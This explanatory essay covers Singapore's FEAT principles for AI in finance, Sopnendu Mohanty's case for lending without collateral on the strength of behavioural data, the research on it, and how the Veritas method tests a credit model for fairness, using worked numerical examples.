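# Sopnendu Mohanty, the FEAT principles and responsible AI in finance

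## Mohanty's role and what the FEAT principles say

Sopnendu Mohanty is a financial technology (fintech) executive who was the first Chief FinTech Officer of the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and the regulator of all its financial firms. Since February 2025 he has led the Global Finance & Technology Network (GFTN), which MAS set up to run conferences, advise governments and invest in start-ups. He has argued publicly for using artificial intelligence to lend to people who have no assets to pledge as collateral.

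Banks use statistical models to decide, or help decide, who gets a loan, what an insurance policy costs and which payments look like fraud. Models can do this quickly and cheaply, but they can also repeat an old prejudice many thousands of times before anyone notices. In November 2018 MAS published the FEAT principles, fourteen non-binding principles on fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency that were meant to guard against such failures. Mohanty worked at MAS at the time, but other people led the writing. The principles leave a great deal to each bank's judgement.

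### From MAS to GFTN

Mohanty spent nearly two decades at the American bank Citigroup before joining MAS, according to *Sopnendu Mohanty*, the biography on GFTN's website. He started at MAS in August 2015, according to *Mr Sopnendu Mohanty*, a profile from A*STAR, the Singaporean research agency on whose board he sits. His role covered development strategy, public infrastructure and policy for technology-driven innovation. Blockhead's *Ex-MAS Fintech Chief Sopnendu Mohanty Takes Helm at GFTN* (2025) credits him with launching the payment service PayNow and driving the Singapore FinTech Festival, a yearly trade gathering. It also credits him with work on the "sandbox" framework, which lets firms test new products in a controlled setting. His job was mostly to promote fintech. MAS as a whole also promoted AI. Markets Media's *MAS Establishes Global Finance & Technology Network* (2024) lists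 AI adoption among the initiatives of Singapore's first phase of fintech growth.

GFTN grew out of the festival. MAS created a not-for-profit company, Elevandi, in 2021 to organise the festival and take it abroad. On 30 October 2024 MAS announced that GFTN would replace Elevandi, as finews.asia reported. At the launch GFTN (2024) described itself as a not-for-profit organisation with four businesses. GFTN Forums runs conferences, GFTN Advisory sells expertise to private clients and helps authorities in developing countries write policy, GFTN Platforms provides digital services to small firms, and GFTN Capital invests in young fintech and climate-technology companies. The commercial side is larger than "not-for-profit" might suggest. Blockhead describes two commercial subsidiaries, one for investment and one for everything else, and in Mohanty's biography GFTN calls itself "a global advisory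 and investment firm".

GFTN's commercial interest in AI is relevant to weighing what Mohanty says about the technology. GFTN stands to gain when banks and start-ups spend money on AI, because such firms are its sponsors, its clients and the companies in its fund. The 2026 Singapore FinTech Festival, which MAS and GFTN organised in November, advertised more than 600 sponsors and exhibitors. In a preview of the festival, *The next chapter of fintech as AI rewrites the game*, Lee (2026) put agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, among the leading technology themes. GFTN's *International Advisory Board* lists the chairmen of Ant Group and Bajaj Finserv, two Asian finance groups with consumer lending businesses.

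Mohanty's arguments may still be right, and he knows the industry from working at a bank, a regulator and now a fund. But claims about the benefits of AI lending need support from someone with less to gain. His statements before 2025 also need some care, because promoting fintech was then his official duty. He has not fully left the regulator either. He still advises MAS, an MAS deputy managing director is deputy chairman of GFTN, and GFTN's chairman, Ravi Menon, formerly ran MAS.

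As of July 2026 GFTN still listed Mohanty as Group Chief Executive Officer, and no report of a departure had appeared by early December.

### Who wrote the principles

On 2 April 2018 MAS announced that it would write a guide to the responsible use of AI and data analytics with the industry, aiming to finish by the end of the year. The announcement, available as Mondo Visione's *Monetary Authority Of Singapore And Financial Industry To Develop Guidance* (2018), listed ten committee members. David Hardoon, then Chief Data Officer of MAS, and Hsieh Fu Hua, a former chairman of the UOB banking group, were the co-chairs. V K Rajah, a senior lawyer, and Teo Swee Lian, a company director, were advisers. The other six were data and technology executives at the insurer Allianz, the banks DBS, Standard Chartered, UOB and OCBC, and the Singapore Exchange.

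Hardoon was the only serving MAS official among the ten, and no consumer organisation had a seat. MAS published the finished principles on 12 November 2018. Its release, in Mondo Visione's *Monetary Authority of Singapore Introduces New FEAT Principles* (2018), lists financial institutions, industry associations, fintech firms, technology providers and academia as sources of comments, but no consumer groups. The firms that would apply the principles therefore had a large influence on the wording, while the published record shows no input from their customers.

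Mohanty's name is in neither release. GFTN and Blockhead credit him with achievements at MAS ranging from payments to the festival, but not with FEAT. As a senior colleague, he may well have commented on drafts, but no known document records it. His public link to the principles dates from 2020, when he became the MAS official quoted on Veritas, the industry project that wrote methods for checking systems against the principles.

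### A refused loan

The document calls the systems it covers AIDA, short for artificial intelligence and data analytics. Because the term includes data analytics, the principles apply to simple models such as statistical scorecards as well as to neural networks. *Principles to Promote Fairness, Ethics, Accountability and Transparency*, an entry in the OECD's database of AI policies, gives their scope as decision-making in the provision of financial products and services. This includes a bank's decision on a loan application.

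In an invented case, a self-employed caterer, aged 62, applies online for S$15,000 to replace a broken oven, and the bank refuses within seconds. The decision came from a scoring model the bank bought from an outside supplier. Its inputs include the caterer's age, repayment record and monthly deposits, which are large in the wedding season and small in between. *Big data, machine learning, consumer protection and privacy*, a report from ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, contains the full wording of the principles. The numbering from 1 to 14 used here follows *Building Trust in AI and Data Analytics* (2018), a guide by PwC, an accounting and consulting firm that also sells help with applying the principles.

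**Fairness (principles 1 to 4).** Under principle 1, a bank should not systematically disadvantage individuals or groups through AIDA-driven decisions unless it can justify those decisions. Because the principle concerns systematic disadvantage, one harsh refusal of the caterer proves little, and the bank has to look at its refusals as a whole to see how it treats people like the caterer. Suppose the model turns down 40 of every 100 applicants over 60 and 25 of every 100 younger ones. The gap might come from lower incomes or fewer working years in which to repay, and the bank might conclude that these reasons justify it.

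Principle 2 concerns the model's inputs. The bank should be able to justify its use of any personal attribute, such as age or sex. A bank can pass this test and fail principle 1, or the reverse. If the bank deletes age from the model, it no longer has to justify age as an input. But the model may still reject older people at the same rate because another input, such as the number of years since a customer opened an account, rises with age. Principle 1 still applies to that outcome.

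The two principles contain no test for whether a reason is good enough. PwC pointed out within weeks of publication that the document neither defines "justified" nor gives criteria for it, so each firm would have to write its own. One bank might accept a higher default rate among older borrowers as sufficient. A stricter bank might also want proof that no other model predicts repayment as well while refusing fewer older borrowers. Both could say that they follow FEAT, yet the caterer might get a loan for the oven from the second bank and not the first.

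Principles 3 and 4 call for regular reviews. Under principle 3, the bank should review and validate its data and models for accuracy and relevance, and to minimise unintentional bias. Under principle 4, it should review the models' decisions to check that the models behave as designed and intended. In the caterer's case, the first review might show that the supplier built the model on data from salaried employees, for whom an empty month signals trouble. The second might show that refusals of self-employed people had jumped since the bank installed the model. The principles don't specify how often the bank should carry out these reviews, or the error rate at which it should withdraw a model.

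**Ethics (principles 5 and 6).** The bank's use of AIDA should fit its own ethical standards, values and codes of conduct, and AIDA-driven decisions should meet at least the same ethical standards as human ones. If the bank forbids its loan officers to turn someone away merely for being old, its model may not do so either. PwC thought this a pragmatic answer to the lack of any globally recognised ethics framework for AI, and it does prevent a bank from using "the computer decided" as an excuse. But the standard is whatever the bank already has, so a bank with an undemanding code of conduct takes on little duty under principle 5, and a model that treats the caterer no worse than a careless loan officer would can satisfy principle 6.

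**Accountability inside the bank (principles 7 to 9).** An appropriate internal authority should approve the use of AIDA in decision-making. The bank is accountable for models from outside suppliers as well as its own, and it should proactively inform management and the board about how it uses AIDA. Principle 8, which covers suppliers, helps the caterer most, because the bank cannot send a complaint on to the company that built the model or use the supplier's secrecy as an excuse. People outside the bank cannot see the other two principles at work, but they ensure that, when something goes wrong, a named person or committee has approved the model and the directors cannot claim never to have heard of it.

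**Accountability to the customer (principles 10 and 11).** The bank should give people ways to enquire about a decision that affects them, appeal against it and ask for a review. When reviewing a decision, the bank should take into account any verified and relevant further data the person supplies. The caterer, for example, could send in three years of tax returns showing that the yearly income is steady even though the monthly deposits are not.

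The bank should then consider the tax returns, but it does not have to change its decision. The wording sets no deadline for the review, so an appeal may be of little use to someone with a broken oven and a wedding to cater next month. Nor does it require a human to carry out the review. PwC found "very little guidance" in the original text on what the channels should look like, how detailed a review should be, when an appeal is justified, and which data count as verified and relevant.

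**Transparency (principles 12 to 14).** The bank should proactively disclose its use of AIDA to the people whose data it uses, as part of its general communication. A paragraph on its website would seem to satisfy principle 12, which does not require a notice in the refusal itself. The other two principles apply only "upon request". If the caterer asks, the bank should explain clearly what data it used and how the data affected the decision (principle 13), and what consequences AIDA-driven decisions may have for the caterer (principle 14), such as whether the refusal will count against a later application. PwC took this to mean explaining the inputs and possible outputs in plain language, without disclosing the underlying intellectual property, and warned that full compliance could require changes to the models.

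These rights are awkward to use because each depends on an earlier step. The caterer can send the right documents only after learning that uneven deposits caused the refusal. To learn that, the caterer must ask for an explanation, which depends on knowing or guessing that a model made the decision. A customer who assumes that a bank officer rejected the application may never ask, and the bank will still have done all that the transparency principles require.

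### How much the text leaves open

MAS itself cautioned that the FEAT principles are not prescriptive, according to OpenGov Asia, despite the long consultation behind them. Firms should consider the principles when they assess or develop their internal frameworks for governing AIDA, according to the text PwC quotes from the document. A bank that considered principle 13 and decided to explain nothing would be acting against the spirit of the text, but the caterer could not enforce FEAT against it, because a non-binding principle gives a customer no legal claim. PwC compared principles 12 to 14 with the transparency rights in the European Union's data protection regulation, which are similar in content but legally binding.

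The amount of effort is flexible too. The principles say firms should match their measures to the materiality of the decision, meaning roughly how much is at stake. This is sensible, since a model that picks which advertisement a customer sees doesn't need a board paper, but the text has no cut-off between a material decision and a minor one. S$15,000 is a tiny sum for a large bank, yet it may decide whether the caterer stays in business. One bank could therefore fully validate its small-loan model every year while another checked its own only lightly, and each could defend its choice as proportionate. The lighter check would apply to the loans that people with little money are most likely to want.

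There is a fair case for writing the principles this way. The same fourteen sentences had to apply to global banks, insurers, asset managers and fintech firms with a handful of staff. OpenGov Asia lists three objectives for the document, one of which was to help firms fit the governance of AIDA to their own business models and structures. A numerical limit on the gap in refusal rates might suit consumer loans but make no sense for fraud alerts. Methods were also changing quickly in 2018, and a fixed rule might have locked firms into existing ones. Hardoon, quoted by Mondo Visione, called the principles "a significant first step", and Hsieh hoped that the industry would use them as a benchmark.

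The principles are weak as a benchmark, though, because two banks can apply them with different definitions of "justified", different review intervals and different ideas of what is material. An outsider can't tell from the text which bank treats the caterer better. MAS began to fill in the missing methods a year later, with Veritas. PwC had advised its clients in 2018 to treat the principles as a "rough blueprint" for rules that might be a few years away, but MAS did not set out its supervisory expectations until nearly eight years later, when it issued its AI Risk Management Guidelines on 7 October 2026.

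## Mohanty's case for AI that lends to people without collateral

While he was at MAS, Mohanty mostly discussed AI in terms of trust. In five announcements connected with Veritas between 2020 and 2023, he made much the same argument, that banks must use AI responsibly because people will not trust it otherwise, and without trust it will not spread through finance. At GFTN in 2025 he turned to who should benefit from AI, arguing that banks should use it to lend to people without collateral.

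### Trust and adoption, 2020 to 2023

In May 2020 banks and technology firms began writing fairness measures for credit scoring and marketing. In an MAS release, published by Finextra as *Monetary Authority of Singapore begins collation of 'fairness' metrics for bank AI*, Mohanty called responsible use "a prerequisite for the greater adoption of AI" in finance. When work on the measures ended in January 2021, he said it would "significantly" improve the trustworthiness of AI and data analytics, and that he wanted Singapore to become a hub for responsible AI in finance (Corneille, 2021, *MAS announces successful conclusion of the first phase of Veritas initiative*).

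That July MAS opened the Global Veritas Challenge, a competition with prizes of S$50,000 for tools that check AI systems against FEAT. Trust "underpins all our AI development efforts", Mohanty said in FutureCIO's *Singapore’s MAS is hunting for responsible AI solutions* (2021). In a MAS release in February 2022, he again linked new methods and software to trust in AI, as well as to innovation. In June 2023 he said in LiquidityFinder's *Singapore's MAS-led Industry Consortium Releases Toolkit for Responsible Use of AI* (2023) that AI was developing so fast that robust frameworks for responsible use had become "critical".

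Mohanty presented responsible AI as good for business, which was probably the best way to interest banks in it. But his argument is also a prediction about how customers behave, and he offered no evidence for it in these statements. Customers like the caterer may not know that a model made the decision, and if they don't, they cannot withhold their trust from it. A bank could therefore adopt more AI without earning anyone's trust. The five statements also leave out people banks do not serve, so a bank could meet every condition in them and still lend only to people with collateral, such as a house.

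### The collateral argument

Mohanty spoke about people without collateral on 23 July 2025, at a conference in Singapore run by the business magazine Fortune. Lim (2025) reported the talk in *Banks should stop using AI to ‘fire hundreds of people’*. A month later, Mohanty repeated the argument in *Why banks should leverage AI to serve more than the affluent* (Mohanty, 2025), an essay for the same magazine.

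Banks usually ask for collateral, so they cannot serve people on low incomes, who have no property or savings to offer. Mohanty called this the "elephant in the room". He argued that an AI model could learn from people's behavior, such as how they use a phone or what they sell, to predict whether they will repay. With good enough models, banks would have "credible, predictive, golden source behavioral data, which will replace the need for collateral". But he complained that banks are using AI to raise productivity, for instance so that they can "fire hundreds of people".

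He had given examples at a fintech conference in Istanbul on 12 June. Mohanty (2025), in *The Next Decade of Financial Transformation*, described Indian start-ups that score borrowers on phone metadata, online shopping and digital payments, and African firms that use mobile-money records and purchases of phone credit. In Latin America, he said, small farmers were getting working capital based on satellite images, crop forecasts and weather models. He called these "inclusion breakthroughs", but named no firms and gave no default rates or prices.

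The appeal is clear for a borrower such as a vegetable seller who has taken payments by phone for four years. The seller has no title deeds or payslip, but the payment record shows the daily takings, the slow months and whether suppliers are paid on time. A loan officer could learn a lot from the record, but the officer's time would cost more than a $50 loan earns, while software can analyze it for almost nothing. Once the seller repays a first small loan, the lender has better evidence for a second, larger one. The cost of staff time also suggests that Mohanty draws too sharp a line between efficiency and inclusion. A bank that spends $20 on staff time for every loan can hardly make $50 loans, so automation that cuts jobs may also make small loans possible.

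Behavioural data can't fully replace collateral. Collateral gives the borrower a strong reason to repay, and it gives the lender something to sell if the borrower doesn't. Behavioural data, such as phone call records, can help a lender choose borrowers, but the lender can't sell the data to recover a bad debt.

A small calculation shows how much this matters. Let *p* be the share of borrowers who default and *r* the share of a failed loan that the lender gets back. Leaving aside running costs and the cost of money, the lender breaks even at the interest rate *i* for which

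(1 − *p*)(1 + *i*) + *pr* = 1.

Suppose 10 in every 100 borrowers default. If collateral returns 80 per cent of each failed loan, the lender needs to charge 2.2 per cent interest to cover its losses. With no collateral and no recovery, it needs 11.1 per cent. To charge 2.2 per cent using prediction alone, it would have to cut defaults to about 2 in 100, mostly by using a model to decide whom to refuse. Better data could therefore bring cheap credit to some people without assets while making it harder for others to borrow. Even a perfect measure of what the essay calls "intent to repay" would not help when an honest borrower falls ill and loses a month's income.

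The argument can still hold, because someone with nothing to pledge cannot get the 2.2 per cent loan anyway, and the real alternative may be a moneylender or no loan. But the price of the new credit matters, and Mohanty says little about it.

### Where the figures come from

According to the August essay, more than one billion people lack access to formal financial systems, and a $5.2 trillion credit gap holds back small businesses in emerging markets. The essay gives no source for either figure.

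The first figure, "more than one billion", looks like the World Bank's count of adults without an account. In Istanbul, Mohanty gave this count as 1.4 billion for 2021, and Mohanty (2025), in *Sopnendu Mohanty Reflects on Singapore's Transformation*, still gave 1.4 billion as the current number ahead of that November's festival. The World Bank's *The Global Findex Database 2025* had by then lowered it to about 1.3 billion, so "more than one billion" is correct. But plenty of people with accounts cannot borrow, so a figure in Lim's report fits the argument better: according to the World Bank, only about a quarter of people in low- and middle-income economies borrowed from a bank or credit card company in 2024.

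The $5.2 trillion figure almost certainly comes from *MSME Finance Gap* (2017), a study by the International Finance Corporation (IFC), the World Bank's arm for private business. The IFC estimated how much formal small firms in developing countries would borrow if they had the credit markets of richer countries, then subtracted what they did borrow. The gap therefore includes firms that never asked for a loan. It covers only developing countries, although Mohanty's festival piece calls it global. An IFC update in 2025 raised the estimate to about $5.7 trillion. Neither estimate separates the part of the gap caused by missing collateral from the part caused by high interest rates, poor bookkeeping or businesses that are too risky.

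### The safeguards

Mohanty argues that AI needs safeguards as well as more data. In March 2025 he told SMBC Group (2025), a Japanese banking group, that the complexity of generative AI could make decisions opaque, "particularly in regard to credit rating", and that GFTN supported the FEAT principles. In Istanbul he pointed to Veritas and the European Union's AI Act, and said that AI must be "governed with as much care as it is built". In the August essay he goes furthest, naming five safeguards that only partly overlap with FEAT.

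| Safeguard in the essay | Nearest part of FEAT | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| AI that regulators can understand | Principles 12 to 14, on transparency | FEAT concerns explanations to customers; the essay mentions only regulators |
| Accountable institutions | Principles 7 to 9, on accountability inside the firm | FEAT is more specific: it covers bought-in models and informing the board |
| Rigorous bias testing | Principles 1 and 3, on systematic disadvantage and on reviewing models | Neither text sets a pass mark |
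| Built-in human oversight | Principle 7, on internal approval | The essay goes further: FEAT does not require a person to review a customer's case |
| Clear channels for appealing major decisions | Principles 10 and 11, on appeals and further data | FEAT has no such limit to major decisions, and says firms should consider relevant new data |

The essay has no counterpart to principle 2, on personal attributes, which is an odd gap in an argument for collecting more data about people. The limit to "major" decisions is also awkward, because the borrowers Mohanty has in mind want small loans. At a fee of 7.5 per cent, a $20 loan earns the lender $1.50, which would pay for very few minutes of a reviewer's time. A lender could check a sample of refusals by hand, or have staff monitor the overall pattern, but it could not give every refused applicant a careful human review and still make money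 on loans of that size.

### Jobs, identity and AI agents

Mohanty worries about job losses among other workers as well as bank staff. At the July 2025 conference he said his biggest priority was now "upskilling", or training workers in new skills, and warned of "a massive economic disaster" without it. In February 2026, at an event in the Indian state of Odisha, he said that nearly 40 per cent of existing skills risked becoming obsolete, according to GFTN's *Odisha Hosts Opening Day of Black Swan Summit India 2026* (2026).

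Mohanty's views on identity bear more directly on lending, because a lender that relies on behavioural data has to know that a set of records belongs to one person. Otherwise a borrower could default under one name and borrow again under another. Mohanty praised Aadhaar, the Indian system that gives every resident a unique number, but he also hoped that identity might move from governments to decentralised networks within ten years: "You don't need a state to control and deliver that trusted ID". Yet his own examples of success relied on state systems. In the Istanbul speech he credited Aadhaar, together with basic bank accounts and mobile phones, with bringing more than 400 million people into the formal financial system, and he praised Singapore's Singpass, another state system. There is a case for decentralisation, because a state can misuse an identity database. But a borrower whose records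 get mixed up with a stranger's needs somebody with the power and the duty to correct them, and Mohanty did not say who that would be.

Mohanty told SMBC Group in March 2025 that AI agents would be the next major innovation, able to make decisions from set rules and experience without continuous input from users. This is hard to reconcile with the human oversight he asked for in August, unless a person sets the limits and checks the results afterwards. GFTN's report on AI agents, *Moving from Hype to Impact* (2026), drew on a closed roundtable at the 2025 festival, but it is the organisation's work and not his own statement. After GFTN's investment arm announced a US$200 million fund for fintech companies, including AI firms, he said in an interview that the growth of new technology should lead to more equitable finance, according to Benzinga's *The Regulator Behind Singapore’s Fintech Miracle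 On His $200M Bet On AI*. In the same interview, he called for "a coordinated global response" to new technology but did not say which rules governments should coordinate.

### How well behavioural data predicts repayment

Research supports Mohanty on prediction. Berg, Burg, Gombović and colleagues (2020), in *On the Rise of FinTechs*, studied more than 250,000 purchases from a German online furniture shop that let customers pay after delivery. They compared a credit bureau score with ten simple digital traces that any website can record, including device type, email provider, time of day and whether customers typed their names in lower case. They measured how often each method ranked a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen payer. Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. The credit score was right 68.3 per cent of the time, the digital traces 69.6 per cent and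 the two together 73.6 per cent. The traces worked just as well for customers who had no credit score.

That is a striking result for data so easy to collect, but these were German shoppers buying furniture, and probably few of them resembled the people in Mohanty's essay. Chioda, Gertler, Higgins and colleagues (2024) studied more similar borrowers in *FinTech Lending to Borrowers with No Credit History*. Working with a large fintech lender in Mexico, they found that transactions on a delivery app effectively predicted repayment among people with no formal credit record. They also noted that fintech lenders still rely on conventional credit scores and lend mainly to people who have a credit record. So the data can do what Mohanty says it can, but the newer lenders he praises have often not used it that way.

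### Proxies and privacy

An accurate prediction can still be unfair. The German traces probably predicted default partly by reflecting wealth, since people with expensive phones tend to be richer and richer people default less. A model that favours iPhone owners is therefore partly sorting people by wealth, which makes it poorly suited to helping the poor. Sex and ethnicity can influence a model in the same way, even if it has no field for them. Suppose a wife and husband share a phone and the account is in his name. Her payments then improve his record, and when she applies for a loan, the lender finds no record for her.

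*Predictably Unequal?* (Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Ramadorai and colleagues, 2022) used data on close to 10 million US mortgages from 2009 to 2013 to compare a traditional statistical model of default with a more flexible machine-learning one. It simulated the loans and interest rates that would follow from each. The machine-learning model predicted default better, slightly increased the number of people who would get a loan, and slightly narrowed the gap in approvals between ethnic groups. But it widened the gap in interest rates, because Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than others to be rated safer than they were under the traditional model. The study covered loans secured by houses and used conventional data, so it doesn't directly test lending based on phone records, but it does show that the same model can increase lending and widen a gap between groups.

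Bias testing, Mohanty's third safeguard, is the right response to this. It would reveal the gap in interest rates, as long as the lender tests rates as well as refusals. It also requires knowing each applicant's sex, which lenders may prefer not to record. In the Mexican study, building separate models for women and men made the allocation of credit fairer with little loss of accuracy. A lender that had deleted sex from its files to be fair could not have built those models.

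The essay gives privacy less attention. None of the five safeguards limits what data a lender may collect, how long it may keep them or whether it may sell them. In Istanbul, Mohanty cited a survey in which only 46 per cent of consumers trusted financial institutions to use their data ethically, and he called for "user control". But control is worth less to someone with no other source of credit, who must either hand over the records on their phone or go without the loan. Those records also cover friends and relatives who never applied for a loan. Explaining a decision to a regulator, or letting an applicant appeal against a refusal, doesn't protect the privacy of any of these people, because the lender already has their data by then.

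### Cheap credit and debt

It is harder to establish whether borrowers end up better off than whether they repay. The most encouraging evidence comes from Kenya, one of the countries in Mohanty's essay. *Fintech and Household Resilience to Shocks* (Suri, Bharadwaj and Jack, 2021) examines M-Shwari, a service that makes small loans without collateral and scores applicants on their use of phones and mobile money. The paper compares people just above the lender's cut-off score with otherwise similar people just below it. Households that qualified were 6.3 percentage points less likely to go without something they needed, such as medicine or school fees, after a bad shock. The loans did not simply replace other borrowing.

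This is real help from a fairly simple score, but it is help with emergencies, while Mohanty's essay is about growing small businesses. The loans were also expensive. M-Shwari charged a fee of 7.5 per cent for a 30-day loan, or about 90 per cent a year without compounding. A family that borrows once for a hospital bill may find the fee well worth paying, but one that borrows every month will spend most of the value of a loan on fees within a year.

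How quickly a lender delivers the money can also affect whether borrowers default. Burlando, Kuhn and Prina (2025), in *Too Fast, Too Furious?*, used records from a digital lender in Mexico where the timing of an application affected how soon the money arrived. Doubling the wait from ten hours to twenty cut the likelihood of default by 21 per cent. The study does not establish why, but one plausible reason is that people borrow less rashly when they have time to think. The result suggests that a short waiting period could be an inexpensive way to protect borrowers, however accurate the lender's model is.

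Mohanty's safeguards concern how a lender reaches its decision. A lender can use a transparent, tested and supervised model and still approve a loan that the borrower cannot afford. Appeals do not help such borrowers either, since people appeal against refusals and these borrowers are harmed by approval. To protect them, a regulator would need rules on price, repeat borrowing and affordability, and neither Mohanty's essay nor FEAT includes any.

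## How Veritas tests a lending system for fairness

Banks can follow Mohanty's call for rigorous bias testing only if they know what to test for, but FEAT gave no procedure for checking a model. According to Gradient Institute's *Designing a practical approach to AI fairness* (2022), MAS asked when it began work on methods: if society demands that banks use AI fairly, "what is the bank to actually do?" In response, Veritas provided a questionnaire, a set of statistical measures and free software that calculates them.

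### From principles to software

MAS announced Veritas on 13 November 2019 with 17 members: itself, the accounting firm EY, the technology investor SGInnovate and 14 financial institutions. None was a consumer organisation. MAS (2019) promised that Veritas would give firms a "verifiable way" to build FEAT into their systems, beginning with customer marketing, risk scoring and fraud detection. Hardoon spoke for MAS at the launch.

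Finextra reported that two teams divided the first year's work. The Singaporean bank UOB and the AI company Element AI worked on credit scoring, while HSBC, the insurer IAG's Firemark Labs and the non-profit research group Gradient Institute worked on marketing. In January 2021 the consortium published a method for assessing fairness, open-source code and a volume of case studies.

By February 2022 the consortium had 27 members, and it released five more white papers along with the first version of the Veritas Toolkit. These extended the work to insurance and to ethics, accountability and transparency, according to Mondo Visione's *Monetary Authority of Singapore-led Industry Consortium Publishes Assessment Methodologies* (2022). Version 2.0 of the toolkit followed in June 2023, when the consortium had 31 members and seven institutions had tried fitting the methods into their own governance.

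### The five parts of the fairness method

The method consists of 18 questions, according to *Assessing AI fairness in finance* (2021) by McCalman, a Gradient Institute researcher who helped write the method. The people who design, build and run a system answer the questions, and an independent assessor then judges how closely the system follows the four fairness principles. *Responsible AI, FEAT & Veritas*, a set of slides by Li, an MAS official, arranges the questions in five parts, A to E, and names three roles: developer, deployer and assessor. For the caterer whose bank refused a S$15,000 loan, the outside supplier would be the developer and the bank would be the deployer.

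In part A, the bank describes what the system is for, whom it affects and how it could help or harm them. The bank then commits to a fairness objective, for instance that applicants over 60 who would repay a loan should be as likely to get one as younger applicants who would repay. McCalman calls this staking a claim. The consortium did not prescribe an objective because people disagree about what fairness requires. In hiring, for example, some people want quotas to correct past discrimination and others want recruiters not to know an applicant's sex, and these policies lead to different people being hired.

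In Part B, the bank checks the data and the model for unintended bias. Much of this depends on the supplier, which knows where the training data came from and whether they included many self-employed people. The bank also has to look for inputs that act as proxies for a personal attribute. For example, the age of an account can indicate the age of its holder.

In part C, the bank measures disadvantage by working out how the harms and benefits it listed in part A fall on different groups. The measure is chosen to suit the system, so a bank worried about wrongful refusals would compare those between groups, while one worried about debt would compare defaults. McCalman notes that most such measures are limited because they count every harm as equal, although losing a credit card may be a nuisance to a rich customer and a disaster for someone short of money.

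Part D covers personal attributes. The bank can run the model with and without the caterer's age and compare the accuracy and the gap between age groups. If age adds almost nothing to accuracy but widens the gap, the bank will struggle to justify using it. Sometimes the comparison favours keeping the attribute, as in HSBC's case study below.

In part E, the assessor looks at how the bank monitors the system once it is running. *Fairness principles for artificial intelligence and data analytics* (Jamieson and Lai, 2021), a commentary by two lawyers, describes HSBC's plan for a marketing campaign. HSBC planned to analyse the system beforehand to catch any large shift, check its output during the campaign, and finish with a review by senior managers.

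A full assessment takes a lot of work, and a large bank may have hundreds of models. The consortium therefore recommended matching the depth of an assessment to the risk. McCalman suggests sorting systems by their complexity, their autonomy, the damage their mistakes can do and the number of people they affect. The bank still decides where to draw the lines between categories, but these criteria improve on FEAT's loose reference to materiality because a model for small loans could rank as high-risk if it affects enough applicants.

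The Veritas method defines "justified" no more precisely than FEAT did. *Bias, Fairness, and Accountability with AI and ML Algorithms* (2021) described a firmer test in American lending rules. An examiner first asked whether a policy hurt a protected group, then whether the lender had a justification, and finally whether an alternative would work as well with less harm. A bank can use the Veritas software to search for alternatives, but it has no duty to adopt any it finds.

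### Measuring a gap between two groups

Three measures illustrate part C. The *approval-rate gap* is the difference between two groups' approval rates. The other two measures count an approval as a "positive". The *true positive rate* is the approval rate among applicants who would repay, and the *false positive rate* is the approval rate among those who would default.

Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups apply for loans. In group A, 800 would repay, and in group B, 600 would, perhaps because incomes in group B are lower. The bank earns $200 on each repaid loan and loses $1,000 on each default. The table shows the results under the bank's first cut-off score and under a looser one for group B.

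| | Group A | Group B, first cut-off | Group B, looser cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved, would repay | 720 of 800 | 480 of 600 | 540 of 600 |
| Approved, would default | 60 of 200 | 80 of 400 | 120 of 400 |
| True positive rate | 90% | 80% | 90% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 20% | 30% |
| Approval rate | 78% | 56% | 66% |
| Bank's profit | $84,000 | $16,000 | −$12,000 |

Under the first cut-off a creditworthy person in group B is twice as likely to be turned down as one in group A, 20 per cent against 10. The looser cut-off removes that difference, and both error rates now match. Yet the approval rates still differ by 12 percentage points. This follows from arithmetic. If *b* is the share of a group that would repay, *T* the true positive rate and *F* the false positive rate, then

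approval rate = *bT* + (1 − *b*)*F*.

When two groups have the same *T* and *F*, the gap in approvals is the difference in *b* multiplied by (*T* − *F*), here 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. The gap disappears only if the groups repay equally often or if the model approves good and bad payers at the same rate. To approve 78 per cent of group B, the bank would have to lend to 780 people when only 600 would repay, so even with a perfect model, 180 of them would default. *Verifiable Fairness* (2023) notes that researchers have proposed tens of fairness measures and proved that some cannot hold at the same time.

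Treating creditworthy applicants equally also costs the bank money. The looser cut-off adds 60 good loans, which earn $12,000, and 40 defaults, which cost $40,000, so the bank is $28,000 worse off. The 40 new defaulters may be worse off too, since they now have debts they cannot pay.

The bank could also make the error rates equal by being stricter with group A. If the model ranks both groups equally well, a tighter cut-off might approve 640 of group A's good payers and 40 of its defaulters, matching group B's original rates of 80 and 20 per cent. The bank would gain $4,000, but 80 more people who would have repaid would be refused loans, and nobody in group B would be better off. The error rates would be equal in either case, so an assessor also needs to see the approvals and the costs.

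The software can calculate such trade-offs between performance and fairness. PyPI's *Veritas Toolkit*, the toolkit's page on the public index of Python software, has an example of a credit-scoring model with groups defined by sex and marital status and a fairness threshold of 80. The number resembles a common rule of thumb that one group's rate should be at least 80 per cent of another's. At the invented bank's first cut-off, group B's approval rate fails that rule, at 72 per cent of group A's, but its true positive rate passes, at 89 per cent. A bank that is free to choose the measure can therefore sometimes determine whether its model passes.

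If the user names no measure, the software selects a primary one. This is convenient but hard to reconcile with the idea that the bank should first think through its own fairness objective. Other functions identify the variables that contribute most to a bias and offer ways to reduce it, such as giving some training examples more weight or changing the cut-off. Setting a separate cut-off for each sex uses a personal attribute, so the bank would have to justify it under principle 2, and it may be illegal in some countries.

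The invented figures show whether refused applicants would have repaid, which real banks never learn. In practice, the bank in the example would see 780 loans to group A and 60 defaults, but not the 80 good payers it turned away, so it could not calculate the true positive rate. It could estimate the missing outcomes from similar borrowers, or lend to a small random sample of people it would normally refuse. A test that uses only past borrowers provides little information about people who never became borrowers, such as the caterer.

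### The methods for ethics, accountability and transparency

UOB, the insurer AXA and the consulting firm Accenture jointly wrote a method for ethics and accountability. Mondo Visione describes it as a framework for measuring ethical practices in numbers, to add to the qualitative checks firms already made. The consortium also wrote a FEAT checklist for use throughout a system's development, so that developers would consider its questions before they finished building the system.

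Standard Chartered, HSBC and the software company Truera wrote the transparency method. A firm uses it to decide whether a system needs explaining, to whom and in how much detail. The toolkit supplies several kinds of explanation. One shuffles the values of a single input, such as monthly deposits, among all applicants and records how much worse the model's predictions become. Another shows how the average prediction changes as an input rises. A third explains the result for a single applicant. This is the one that could help the caterer, because it might show that uneven deposits had lowered the score. The bank would still have to turn the chart into a sentence that a customer could use in an appeal.

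### Case studies and pilots

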